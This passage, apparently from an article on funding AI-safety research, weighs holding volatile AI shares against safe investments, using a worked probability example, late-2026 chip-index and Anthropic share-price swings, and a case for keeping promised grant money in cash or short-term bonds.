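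Suppose AI shares have a 90 percent chance of gaining 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent. Their average gain is 10 percent, the same as a safe investment that gains 10 percent for certain. If other funders' budgets stay constant, AI shares are the better choice whenever research is worth more in a boom than in a crash. But if those budgets rise and fall with AI shares, the value of research grows with the logarithm of total spending, and the funder is a small part of the field, then AI shares are better only if research is worth more than six times as much in a boom as in a crash. The threshold is higher because AI shares give the funder extra money when other funders also have more, while the safe investment leaves it with money after a crash, when other funders have little.

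Research might well be worth six times as much in a boom. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that funding matters much less after a crash, presumably because dangerous AI would be further away. But a crash could leave good research teams without money while companies with other sources of income keep developing AI.

Share prices can also fall while AI keeps improving. The market news site 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. METR found that AI capabilities were improving rapidly in that period. Investors care about profits and borrowing costs as well as AI capabilities. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23. By December 4, according to Fortune, they were about 45 percent above the $83 offer price, which made the founders' pledge worth more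 than $160 billion.

These swings are a serious problem for a funder with large payments due soon. If a funder had put the $108 million for a third-stage grant into the chip index at the start of October, it would have had about $81 million at the end of November. Money that a funder has promised to a research team, or expects to need within a year, is safer in cash or short-term bonds.
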